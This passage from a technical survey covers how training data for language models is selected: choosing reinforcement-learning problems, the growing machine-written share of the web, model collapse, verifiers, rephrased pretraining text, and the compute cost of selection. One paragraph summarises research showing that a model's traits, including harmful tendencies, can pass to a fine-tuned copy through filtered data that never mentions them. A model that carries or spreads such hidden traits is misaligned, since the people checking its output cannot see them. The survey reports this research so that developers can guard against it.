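*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises the further objection that dynamic sampling strengthens the penalty for wrong attempts at hard problems much more than the reward for right ones. With eight attempts per problem and a pass rate of 5%, the average penalty for a wrong attempt becomes 3.3 times as large, while the average reward for a right one hardly changes. But right attempts also rise from 5% of all attempts to 15% of those kept. In the basic GRPO update these effects cancel on average, so dynamic sampling makes the update from such a problem larger without changing its direction. The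 imbalance would matter more if another part of the training method treated rewards and penalties differently.

### LIMR and the single training problem

Li and colleagues looked for a fixed subset of problems that would work throughout training. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all 8,523 problems in their pool and recorded each problem's average reward in every epoch. They then scored each problem by how closely its rewards followed the average for the whole pool:

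score = 1 − sum of (problem's reward − pool average)² / sum of (1 − pool average)²,

where both sums run over the epochs. Suppose the pool average rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.6. A problem whose reward goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.98, while one that the model always solves scores 0. Keeping the problems that scored above 0.6 left 1,389.

| Training problems | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of three tests |
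|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 52.4 | 40.5 |
| 1,389 at random | 25.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| 1,389 by score | 32.5 | 78.0 | 58.1 |
| All 8,523 | 32.5 | 76.6 | 57.0 |

Training on the chosen subset matched training on the full pool and clearly beat training on the random subset. But calculating the scores takes a training run on the full pool, so the method can save compute only on later runs.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem and raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the score from training on 1,209 problems. Almost every problem they tried individually raised the score by at least 30 points, except those the model could hardly ever solve.

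Test scores kept rising long after the model had nearly mastered its one problem. The zero-advantage rule allows this because each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, with eight attempts at each. Even at a pass rate of 99%, about ten of the 128 groups would contain a failure.

The model is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from one problem. One problem that worked well was to find a wind speed. Its recorded answer was 12.8, but the correct value is about 12.7, which the model already gave more than half the time before this training. Wang and colleagues found that much of the gain, with one problem or with the full set, could come from learning to present answers in the expected format. Training with only a term that encouraged varied output, and no reward for right answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points.

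Later work suggests that the result depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training on one problem worked only where the model was already well suited to the task. Even then, it did worse than training on the full set, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 65.2% on MATH500 instead of 71.0%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports large gains for Qwen3-8B even when training rewarded wrong answers, while scores for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B stayed low. Its explanation is that such training helps Qwen models recall benchmark answers they had already memorised.

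Memorisation probably does not explain all of the gains, since Wang and colleagues also saw gains with a Llama model. Still, a high score on MATH500 after training a Qwen model on few problems is weak evidence that those problems were well chosen. LIMR's results have the same weakness, though its comparison with a random subset is more informative than the score alone. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) continues the search for a single best problem, choosing from about 500 machine-written candidates. A convincing test of problem selection would include several model families, randomly chosen problems and deliberately wrong rewards.

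### Choosing problems by gradient

A pass rate near 50% shows that a problem produces a training signal, but not that the signal is useful. If a faulty checker marks answers right or wrong at random, the problem has a pass rate of 50% and looks ideal.

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) chooses problems by the direction of their gradients. In each round, the current model makes 16 attempts at each of up to 200 trusted target problems, and the program averages the resulting gradients. It computes a gradient for each of 5,120 candidate problems in the same way, then trains the model on the 1,280 whose gradients are closest in direction to the target average. Because each round uses the updated model, the selection can change as the model learns.

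Yang and colleagues tested the method on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in three situations. In the first, they replaced the rewards for half the problems with coin flips. In the second, the target was an arithmetic game that made up only 12% of the pool. In the third, they used a large collection of ordinary problems from the web. The scores are average accuracies on separate test questions.

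| Selection | Half the rewards random | Target task rare | Web problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2 | 10.4 | 45.0 |
| Pass rate closest to 50% | 15.2 | 15.2 | 44.3 |
| Gradient similarity within the pool | 39.1 | 28.2 | 45.0 |
| GradAlign | 44.4 | 34.0 | 47.1 |

With random rewards, 82% of the problems the pass-rate rule first selected were corrupted, compared with 18% for GradAlign. Choosing problems by pass rate alone is therefore risky when the checker is unreliable. The rare-target test is less demanding than it looks, because a developer who knew the target was an arithmetic game could probably pick out those problems by their format.

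The gain on ordinary web problems, probably the most common situation in practice, was only 2.1 points. Yang and colleagues estimate that the method increases computation by about 65%, although counting attempts with their formula gives 52%. The extra computation could instead go toward longer training with random selection, but in one of their runs, accuracy with random selection began to fall after 120 steps, so longer training would not have closed the gap there.

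Like other influence methods, GradAlign depends on its target set. Ten target problems were enough for the arithmetic game, where GradAlign reached 32.7%, but a broader ability would probably need more. The method is most useful when a developer has a large pool of problems with doubtful answers and a small set with reliable answers.

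## Selecting among machine-written text

The worked solutions used to train reasoning models mostly come from other models. Developers now also pretrain on large amounts of machine-written text, partly because they expect to run short of human-written text. Models can write more text than anyone could train on, so choosing which text to use is harder than producing it.

### The supply of human text

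In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much public text people have written. They started with about 250 billion pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they got a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web. They assumed that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough for training and that repeating it is equivalent to having up to five times as much. They estimated the effective supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

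At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs would need about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expect the largest runs to use up the supply in about 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. In 2022 they had predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text by 2024. They raised their estimate after other researchers showed that models can learn from several passes over the same data and that well-filtered web text can beat curated collections, which meant that better selection had in effect enlarged the supply.

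Machine-written text has no such limit. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year. At that rate, one company would produce as much text as the effective supply of human text in under seven years.

### The machine-written share of the web

Much of this text ends up on web pages, and so in the crawls that developers use for pretraining. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025.

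They used two detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of machine-written text, and corrected for the mistakes of both. Pages from before 2022 showed how often the detectors wrongly flagged human text, and labelled test sets showed how much machine-written text they missed. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

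If a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 80% of machine-written ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model in which the error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found clear signs of AI writing on only 10% of English pages collected in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the share it flagged without correcting for its errors. Correcting for errors could explain the whole gap only if the detector missed more than two thirds of machine-written pages, so the teams probably also differed in how much AI editing they counted as AI writing.

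The share is higher among newer pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Pew Research Center, which published their work, cites a separate study of the Internet Archive that found AI text on 35% of newly published websites.

A developer who wants human text can use older crawls, which contain almost no machine-written pages, or favor sites that tend to have fewer of them. In the August 2026 crawl, Visokay and colleagues put the machine-written share at about 6% on .edu and .gov sites, compared with 29.5% on .com sites. It was also lower on sites that many important sites link to (11.6%) than on the least connected ones (27.5%). Removing every page that a detector flags is less reliable. Binoculars, one of the study's two detectors, caught only 15% of the machine-written text in a test on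 languages other than English.

An ordinary quality filter might increase the share of machine-written text. The DCLM classifier's positive examples include machine-written answers, so the classifier may give high scores to web pages written in the same style.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues described the danger of carelessly training on machine-written text in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a language model on human text, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated this over several generations. In a decline called model collapse, the models gradually stopped producing the rarer kinds of text, and their output became repetitive and eventually nonsensical.

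Subjects can disappear from machine-written text partly by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about beekeeping, and each model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the next model never learns about beekeeping and cannot write about it, so the subject is lost for good. Common subjects are safe for much longer, so rare ones disappear first.

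Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the result depends on discarding the old data. When they kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, their models did not collapse. They proved that, for linear regression, the error keeps growing if new data replaces old, but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulates. In the example above, the original beekeeping document would still be available to every later model.

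Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since they keep old crawls. But Dohmatob and colleagues doubt that it will remain practical as data sets grow. If each round adds as much machine-written text as there was human text at the start, only a tenth of the pool is human after nine rounds. A developer who has enough compute to train on only a tenth of the pool, and picks it at random, gets mostly machine-written text, so keeping the human text isn't enough without a way to select it.

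### How a verifier changes the result

A developer can also check the machine-written examples. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects them, such as a program that runs code, a language model or a person. If a generator is right with probability p, and the verifier passes a share t of correct examples and a share f of wrong ones, then

correct share of the accepted examples = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

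Suppose a verifier passes 90% of correct examples and 20% of wrong ones. The last column of the table adds a second verifier with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Generator is right | Accepted | Correct after one verifier | Correct after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 62% | 87% | 97% |
| 10% of the time | 27% | 33% | 69% |

For any generator, the verifier multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong examples by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. The examples it accepts from a fairly good generator are therefore mostly correct, but two thirds of those it accepts from the poor generator are still wrong. The verifier also rejects more of the poor generator's work, so getting 1,000 accepted examples takes about 3,700 attempts, compared with about 1,600 from the better generator.

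The same calculation applies to one generator that is good at easy problems and poor at hard ones. If it solves 60% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, a set that starts with equal numbers of each will contain only 30% hard problems after checking, and most of the remaining errors will be in the solutions to those problems.

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025), Feng and colleagues studied verifiers that keep an example only if its label matches their own answer, and concluded that even an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues extended this theory to verifiers that also judge difficulty, and tested it on ImageNet by repeatedly retraining an image model on labels it had assigned itself. The model got worse over the rounds when trained on all the images, but its accuracy held steady when it was trained only on hard images with valid labels.

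The experiment supports the general idea, but it tests a milder version of the problem than language models can face. The photographs were real in every round, and only the labels came from a model. A language model that trains on its own writing can lose the real inputs as well. Dohmatob and colleagues also describe using a single pretrained model both to label images and to choose which ones to keep. If the model choosing the images stayed fixed while the other model was retrained, it would have added information that a closed loop lacks.

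The result also does not follow directly from their main theorem, which says that easy examples are best when the labels come from a poor generator. They describe a model in danger of collapse as a poor generator, yet hard examples worked in the experiment. This is probably because the validity check removes many of the wrong labels that would otherwise make hard examples harmful.

### Rephrasing web pages

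Developers can also reduce the risk by having a model rephrase existing documents, for example as lists of questions and answers. The facts should come from the documents, so the model is less likely to make them up or to write repeatedly about the same few subjects.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared rephrased web pages with "textbooks" that a model wrote from a few keywords or an outline. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But with larger amounts of training data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

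The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, so a good filter might have achieved part of the gain. The speedup also doesn't count the compute used for rewriting. If a 7-billion-parameter model rewrites a third of the text for a 1-billion-parameter model, and each rewrite is as long as its source, the rewriting takes about 9 billion FLOPs per training token, compared with 6 billion for the training. If the text were used only once, counting the rewriting would reduce a speedup of 5 to 10 times to about 2 to 4 times.

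Kang and colleagues also tested a claim from earlier work on model collapse that even 1% of machine-written text can do lasting harm. They found no sign of this in models trained on rephrased text, but models trained on machine-written textbooks showed some of the predicted damage. Their experiments covered only one generation of training, so they cannot rule out a slower decline over many generations.

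Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared ways of rephrasing text. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, usually half rephrased text and half the best-rated pages from FineWeb. The scores below are averages over 12 tests. For comparison, a model trained on DCLM scored 13.8, and one trained on only the best-rated FineWeb pages scored 11.8.

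| Format of the rephrased text | Rephrased text only | Half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Table with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorial | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Adding web text improved results for every format, mostly on tests of everyday language and common sense. With the best generator, results peaked when 60% to 80% of the training text was rephrased, whereas Kang and colleagues found the best share to be around 30%. The two teams probably differ because they measured success differently. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary human writing, which favours training on more of it. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, which look more like the rephrased text. In one of their comparisons, the table format raised the score on the SQuAD reading test by 18.7 points, enough to add about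 1.6 points to the average.

Neither team found that a very large generator was worth the extra compute. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one. Niklaus and colleagues found little gain beyond about 1 billion parameters, except with a more complicated prompt.

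### Choosing the pages to rephrase

The choice of source pages still matters. When Niklaus and colleagues rewrote low-rated pages as tutorials and mixed them with the best-rated pages, the score was 13.0. Rewriting the best-rated pages instead raised it to 14.3. But the mix with rewritten low-rated pages still beat training on the best-rated pages alone, so rephrasing can make useful training data from text that a filter would discard.

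In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA used quality scores to decide how a model should rewrite web pages at scale. They scored each page with three quality classifiers and used the highest score. A 12-billion-parameter model rewrote the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors, and turned the best ones into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. To test each data set, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, 73% of them from that data set.

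| Web data | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| All of Nemotron-CC | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Best part of Nemotron-CC | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The best part contains about 0.6 trillion tokens of top-scoring web pages and 0.5 trillion tokens of questions and answers, so its lead reflects both filtering and rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues later tested NVIDIA's five prompts separately. The question-and-answer prompt scored 14.6, above DCLM's 13.8, while the other four scored between 11.8 and 13.2. This suggests that the format of the rewritten text probably contributed to NVIDIA's gain.

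The largest claimed gains come from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes the company's rephrasing method and tests it in a mixture of 40% rephrased text and 60% RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web data set. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of this mixture averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, compared with 56.6% for RedPajama alone and 61.1% when the rephrased part came from Nemotron-CC. It matched the RedPajama model with 7.7 times fewer tokens and the Nemotron-CC model with 2.7 times fewer.

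The smaller figure is more useful, because almost any careful selection should beat lightly cleaned text. Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of rephrasing, since DatologyAI applied its method to pages it had first selected with its own filters. Its chief executive, Ari Morcos, a co-author of Sorscher and colleagues' paper on pruning, says this order is essential. In his talk *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier* (2026), he said that rephrasing randomly chosen documents does not work as well as selecting good ones first. He also said that commercial incentives discourage companies from publishing their best curation methods, which makes such claims hard to check. Niklaus and colleagues released their data and prompts, so their results are better evidence that source quality matters, though they show a smaller effect.

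### Rephrasing what the model has not learned

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used rephrasing to get more out of a small supply of human text. They gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters only 2 tokens of human text per parameter, a tenth of the 20 usually recommended. They trained a 1-billion-parameter generator to rewrite this text so that the results were well written, faithful to the source and useful to the model at its current stage of training.

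To measure how useful each rewrite was, Yu and Xiong trained a copy of the model on a small reference set and recorded how much its loss on the rewrite fell. This reverses the usual influence calculation, which measures how training on an example affects loss on the reference set. For a small training step, the two effects are about equal because both depend on the same dot product of gradients. The reversed version needs only two forward passes per rewrite. Whenever the model stopped improving, they updated the generator and rewrote the text again.

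Measured by the amount of fresh human text it could replace, the method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as simple repetition. Yu and Xiong conclude that developers are underusing their human text, not exhausting it. The two larger models did better with the rewrites than with the same amount of fresh human text. One possible reason is that the generator had learned from far more text than the models received, and some of its knowledge may have passed into the rewrites despite the reward for faithfulness. Another is that many of the rewrites were questions and answers, like the tests.

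### Risks of letting models choose

A model that selects training text can reduce the text's variety without any example looking bad. Niklaus and colleagues compared mathematics problems written by two generators of the same size, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, every Qwen3 output had a properly marked problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. A verifier that checked format would have passed more of Qwen3's outputs. But across four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.6, compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen3's.

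Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to "template collapse". In a larger sample of 10,000 outputs, 7,619 of Qwen3's began with the same word, "Problem", while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. But rigid formatting correlated only weakly with lower scores across their experiments (−0.29), and SmolLM2's special training in rewriting text may also explain its success. A developer should at least count repeated openings and phrases before accepting a large batch of machine-written text.

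Shared errors are a second danger. The table of verifiers is based on the assumption that the second verifier's mistakes are independent of the first's. If the second makes the same mistakes, it accepts everything the first accepted, and the poor generator's output stays 33% correct instead of rising to 69%. Two versions of the same model may well share many mistakes, and so may a generator and a verifier that were trained on similar data. A program that runs code or checks a proof is safer because its errors have little to do with the generator's.

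Some effects of training on machine-written text are not visible in the text itself. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that did not fit the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy also developed a preference for owls, though the data never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way.

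The effect generally did not occur when the two models started with different parameters. Cloud and colleagues explain this by showing that when two models start with the same parameters, a small training step on one model's output moves the other model towards the first, whatever the output is about. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another model built from the same base, and probably much smaller when rephrased text is used to train a new model from scratch. Reading or scoring the examples cannot reveal the problem, so developers need to record which model wrote each one and test that model's behaviour as well as its output.

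### Larger models and lighter filtering

Some evidence suggests that selection will matter less as models grow. Mohri and colleagues expect unfiltered web text to work better than filtered text once computing is plentiful enough. Villalobos and colleagues do not consider data selection a very promising answer to the shortage of text, because its gains tend to be modest. They cite one method that helped less than tripling the data would have, and another that helped about as much as adding 20% more data. Those examples date from 2023, and several later filters have done considerably better.

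Kang and colleagues found a similar trend for rephrased text. When they extrapolated their curves to models far larger than the 3 billion parameters they had tested, the best mixtures contained less rephrased text. That would make sense if larger models learn more easily from messy pages, but such a long extrapolation may be unreliable.

Larger models may tolerate machine-written errors less well than human ones. In Mohri and colleagues' account, a large model can tolerate wrong examples as long as correct ones outnumber them. Human mistakes on a subject often differ from page to page, whereas a generator can repeat the same wrong answer thousands of times in prose as fluent as its correct answers. If such text becomes the most common source on a subject, a larger model will learn the error more thoroughly. Checking this kind of text for correctness should remain useful even if general quality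 filters do not.

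## Checking the result, its cost and what was removed

After selecting a subset, a developer has to check whether it trains a better model than random data would for the same total compute. The developer also needs to know what kinds of text the selection removed, because an average test score can hide the effect of losing them.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose the pool has D tokens, the model to be trained has M parameters, and a scoring model with m parameters reads the whole pool. Scoring takes 2mD FLOPs, one pass of training over the whole pool takes 6MD, and one pass over a share f of it takes 6MfD. Selection saves computing compared with training on everything only if

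2mD + 6MfD < 6MD, or m < 3M(1 − f).

If the score needs gradients, scoring takes 6mD and the condition becomes m < M(1 − f). For a 7-billion-parameter model and a 10% subset, the scoring model must have fewer than 18.9 billion parameters if the score needs only forward passes, and fewer than 6.3 billion if it needs gradients.

This condition is easy to meet, but a random tenth of the pool saves even more. The harder test is to spend the whole budget, including the computing for scoring, on random data. That budget would pay for one pass over a random share of

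f + m / (3M), or f + m / M if the score needs gradients.

With a 1-billion-parameter scoring model, training on the selected 10% of the data has to give better results than training on a random 14.8%. The table gives the random share for scoring models of other sizes.

| Parameters in the scoring model | Random share, forward passes only | Random share, with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10.5% | 11.4% |
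| 1 billion | 14.8% | 24.3% |
| 7 billion | 43.3% | more than the whole pool |

The comparison gets harder as the selection gets stricter, because scoring takes the same amount of computing no matter how little data the developer keeps. DCLM-Baseline keeps 1.6% of its pool. For a subset of that size, using the 1-billion-parameter scorer raises the random share to 6.4%, four times the size of the subset. A strict filter therefore needs a very small scoring model, such as fastText.

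If K training runs use the same scores, they split the compute spent on scoring, and the random share for each run falls to f + m / (3MK). With ten runs, the subset chosen with the 1-billion-parameter scorer has to beat a random subset of only 10.5% of the data. Training for several passes over the subset has the same effect. But however often the developer reuses the scores, the selected subset still has to beat a random subset of its own size.

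The formula leaves out any compute used to train the scoring model or to label examples for it with a larger model. A developer who tried ten filters and kept the best should count the compute used for all ten.

### The cost of selecting fine-tuning data

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, applied this kind of accounting to instruction tuning. They fine-tuned more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2.5% to 100% of a pool of about 100 million tokens. They tested the models on MMLU, BBH and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

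They compared random selection with four kinds of scoring:

- BM25, a formula from search engines that compares the words in two texts, took about 10⁸ FLOPs.
- Similarity of embeddings from a small model took 4.4 × 10¹⁶.
- Perplexity under a 7-billion-parameter model took 1.5 × 10¹⁸.
- LESS, which compares gradients from a model of the same size, took 8.3 × 10¹⁸.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over the whole pool takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so choosing the data with LESS took nearly twice as much computation as training on all of it would have.

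LESS did best when Yin and Rush compared subsets of equal size. When they compared methods at equal total compute, BM25 and embeddings did better for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. Perplexity and LESS did better only for the 70-billion-parameter model, and only with subsets of more than about 5% of the data. Yin and Rush estimate from fitted curves that perplexity is worth the compute it uses when the trained model is about 5 times the size of the scoring model, and that gradient-based selection is worth it at about 10 times the size.

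These ratios are more demanding than the break-even condition because the competing methods need almost no compute. They are also rough, since they come from models of only a few sizes and from curves that assume every method eventually reaches the same score. Reuse also helped here, because when Yin and Rush divided the compute used by LESS among several target tasks, LESS matched the best alternatives at 10 tasks and beat them at 20.

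Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, found a similar pattern when they trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters to write less toxic text. Two compute-heavy methods, one that selects by gradient size and one that draws examples from every level of difficulty, brought little benefit, and random selection remained effective for larger models. Their own method, which needs less computation and favours examples far from the centre of their cluster, gave the best balance of results, though partly on combined scores that they designed.

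### Sixteen budgets for training on images

The most thorough measurements so far come from image classification. In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared 11 selection methods on four image datasets, with five subset sizes and three random seeds, and released the results of 1,674 runs. They timed selection and training on a single machine with nothing else running so that the times would be comparable.

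On two of the collections, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, they set eight time budgets each and let every method use its best combination of subset size and number of passes. Simple strategies won at all 16 budgets:

- training on all the data for fewer passes won eight
- drawing a new random subset for every pass won six
- a fixed random subset with equal numbers from each class won two.

At the three smallest budgets on each collection, none of the six complex selectors that Liu and Han timed could finish scoring and then train a model within the budget. They did not count selection against the budget for three other complex selectors, but these did not win either. The winner's lead over the best complex method ranged from 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points.

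The narrowest wins are uncertain, but the overall pattern is much more reliable. When Liu and Han randomly varied each cost estimate by up to 10%, a complex method performed best at one or more CIFAR-10 budgets in 17% of the trials, and at one or more Tiny ImageNet budgets in 9%.

On ImageNet, they compared strategies that each took about 17 hours.

| Strategy | Share of images | Passes | Hours spent selecting | Accuracy |
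|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 100% | 44 | 0 | 66.2% |
| Random, balanced by class | 70% | 63 | 0 | 65.8% |
| Herding | 50% | 59 | 5.5 | 64.1% |
| EL2N (one run) | 50% | 40 | 9.1 | 61.3% |

Herding picks images one at a time so that their average embedding stays close to the class average. Liu and Han estimate that it spends 95% to 99% of its selection time scanning the full data set, which takes equally long for any subset size. At a subset size of 5%, selection took 62% to 77% of the total time for the complex methods they timed on ImageNet.

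Herding chose better images than random selection in some cases. On Tiny ImageNet, training on a tenth of the data chosen by Herding gave 3.9 points more accuracy than training on a random tenth. But a random 14% would have matched it, and the time spent on selection would have been enough to train on a random 30%. Liu and Han compared accuracy gains with the time required for three datasets and three subset sizes, which gave 54 results for complex selectors. All 54 took more time than random selection, 34 also had lower accuracy, and only 9 improved accuracy by more than one point.

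Even when Liu and Han set Herding's selection time to zero, it was still not the best method at any of the 16 budgets, so slow selection was not its only weakness. They also found that scanning only half of Tiny ImageNet preserved 92% of Herding's advantage over random selection for a 5% subset and 73% for a 10% subset, so developers could considerably reduce selection time.

The worst results came from keeping only the hardest examples. Training on the 5% of CIFAR-10 that EL2N scored as hardest gave 14.98% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.52%. Part of the cause was measuring difficulty after only one pass through the training data. Measuring it after 20 passes raised accuracy to 32%, still about 30 points below random selection. With at least half of the data, difficulty scores often gave the best accuracy, but the methods differed little.

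The study covers images, and Liu and Han leave language pretraining to future work. Their image collections were already curated, whereas a web pool contains spam that a filter can remove. Their scoring models were as large as the models they trained, while a text filter can be thousands of times smaller. The results are strong evidence for counting selection time, but they don't show that filters that use little compute fail on web text.

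### Small runs as forecasts

Developers usually choose between pretraining data sets by training small models on each. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this leads to the right choice. The study used 25 data sets that differed in source, deduplication and filtering. It trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. It treated the ranking of the data sets from the 1-billion-parameter models, scored on ten multiple-choice tests, as the correct one.

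The 25 data sets form 300 pairs. Using models with 150 million parameters, Magnusson and colleagues identified the better data set in about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and were wrong on about 60. They trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. A 150-million-parameter run therefore takes about 2% as much compute as a 1-billion-parameter run, and testing all 25 data sets at the smaller size takes about half as much as one large run.

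Some of the errors arise because one data set is better for small models and another for large ones. A ranking at one model size can't reveal such a crossover. Fitting a curve to results from several sizes could in principle, but Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing this, and none was more accurate than a single-size ranking that used the same compute.

The choice of measurement matters more. Small models get most programming problems wrong, so their HumanEval scores hardly differ between data sets, but the probability they assign to the correct solution does. Using this probability instead of the score raised the share of correct choices between data sets from little better than chance to about 80% for two programming tests, but did not help with two mathematics tests.

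Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They ran small models on worked solutions written by a larger model and measured how often the next token was among the small model's five most likely predictions, giving common tokens more weight. This measure ranked more than 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly with about 0.001% of the compute of the large runs. However, they chose it from 80 candidates after seeing how each performed on the same 25 data sets, so it may work less well on new ones. They also had no comparable set of models for testing data selection on hard reasoning problems.

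### When the settings decide the winner

*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every data set at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this can produce the wrong ranking. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM-Baseline and on a version of it with stricter deduplication. DCLM-Baseline did better at one learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the order.

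The effect of a single training step shows how this can happen. If g is the gradient on the training data, g_v the gradient on the validation data and H the Hessian of the validation loss, a step with learning rate η changes the validation loss by about

−η (g_v · g) + (η² / 2) gᵀHg.

The first term is the one-step influence estimate, and the second measures how much the curvature of the loss reduces the benefit. Suppose g_v · g is 1.0 for data set A and 0.8 for data set B, while gᵀHg is 10 for A and 2 for B. With η at 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0079. With η at 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.07, so the ranking reverses.

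Developers normally tune the settings of a large run to its data, so Wang and colleagues argue that each data set should be judged at its own best settings. Tuning every small run takes a lot of computing, so they propose instead using a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the second term negligible. They compared 23 data sets and tuned the larger models separately for each. The rank correlation between small and larger models was below 0.75 with ordinary learning rates, but with very low ones it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model.

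The method's formula gives it a weakness. At a very low learning rate, the ranking depends mainly on how closely the training data resembles the validation data, so a developer who validates on encyclopaedia articles will tend to choose text like an encyclopaedia. Wang and colleagues tested the method only on single passes over the data, with models of at most 1 billion parameters.

Repeated data makes small runs less reliable for predicting how larger models will perform. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that a 35-million-parameter model trained on text derived from Wikipedia had a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24. For an 80-million-parameter model, little more than twice the size, the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions than with 36.

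Larger training budgets favour looser filters, so a filter chosen in a small run will tend to be too strict for a large one. Comparing filters at two or three model sizes gives some warning of this, because a performance gap that shrinks as the models grow may later reverse.

### Seeds, tuning and errors in baselines

Two runs on the same data give different scores if they start from different random parameters or use the data in a different order. For some data sets, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points on most of their tests, even for models with 1 billion parameters. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the difference between single runs on two data sets has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Averaging three runs on each data set lowers it to 1.6. A one-point lead on one test is therefore weak evidence that one data set is better, though an average over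 many tests usually varies less.

A badly tuned baseline can create a larger false gain than chance does. Liu and Han trained a model on a random half of CIFAR-10 for 20 passes and got 81.8% accuracy with their standard learning rate. Halving the rate raised accuracy to 87.8% in a single run. A developer who tuned only the proposed method could mistake such an improvement for the effect of better data.

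Errors in code can also distort comparisons between methods. Liu and Han corrected nine errors in DeepCore, a widely used collection of selection methods. In its version of Herding, a reversed sign made the program choose the worst match at each step instead of the best. This lowered accuracy by 5.9 points when training on a tenth of CIFAR-10, so any method compared with that version had an unfairly weak baseline.

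### Keeping the target and the test apart

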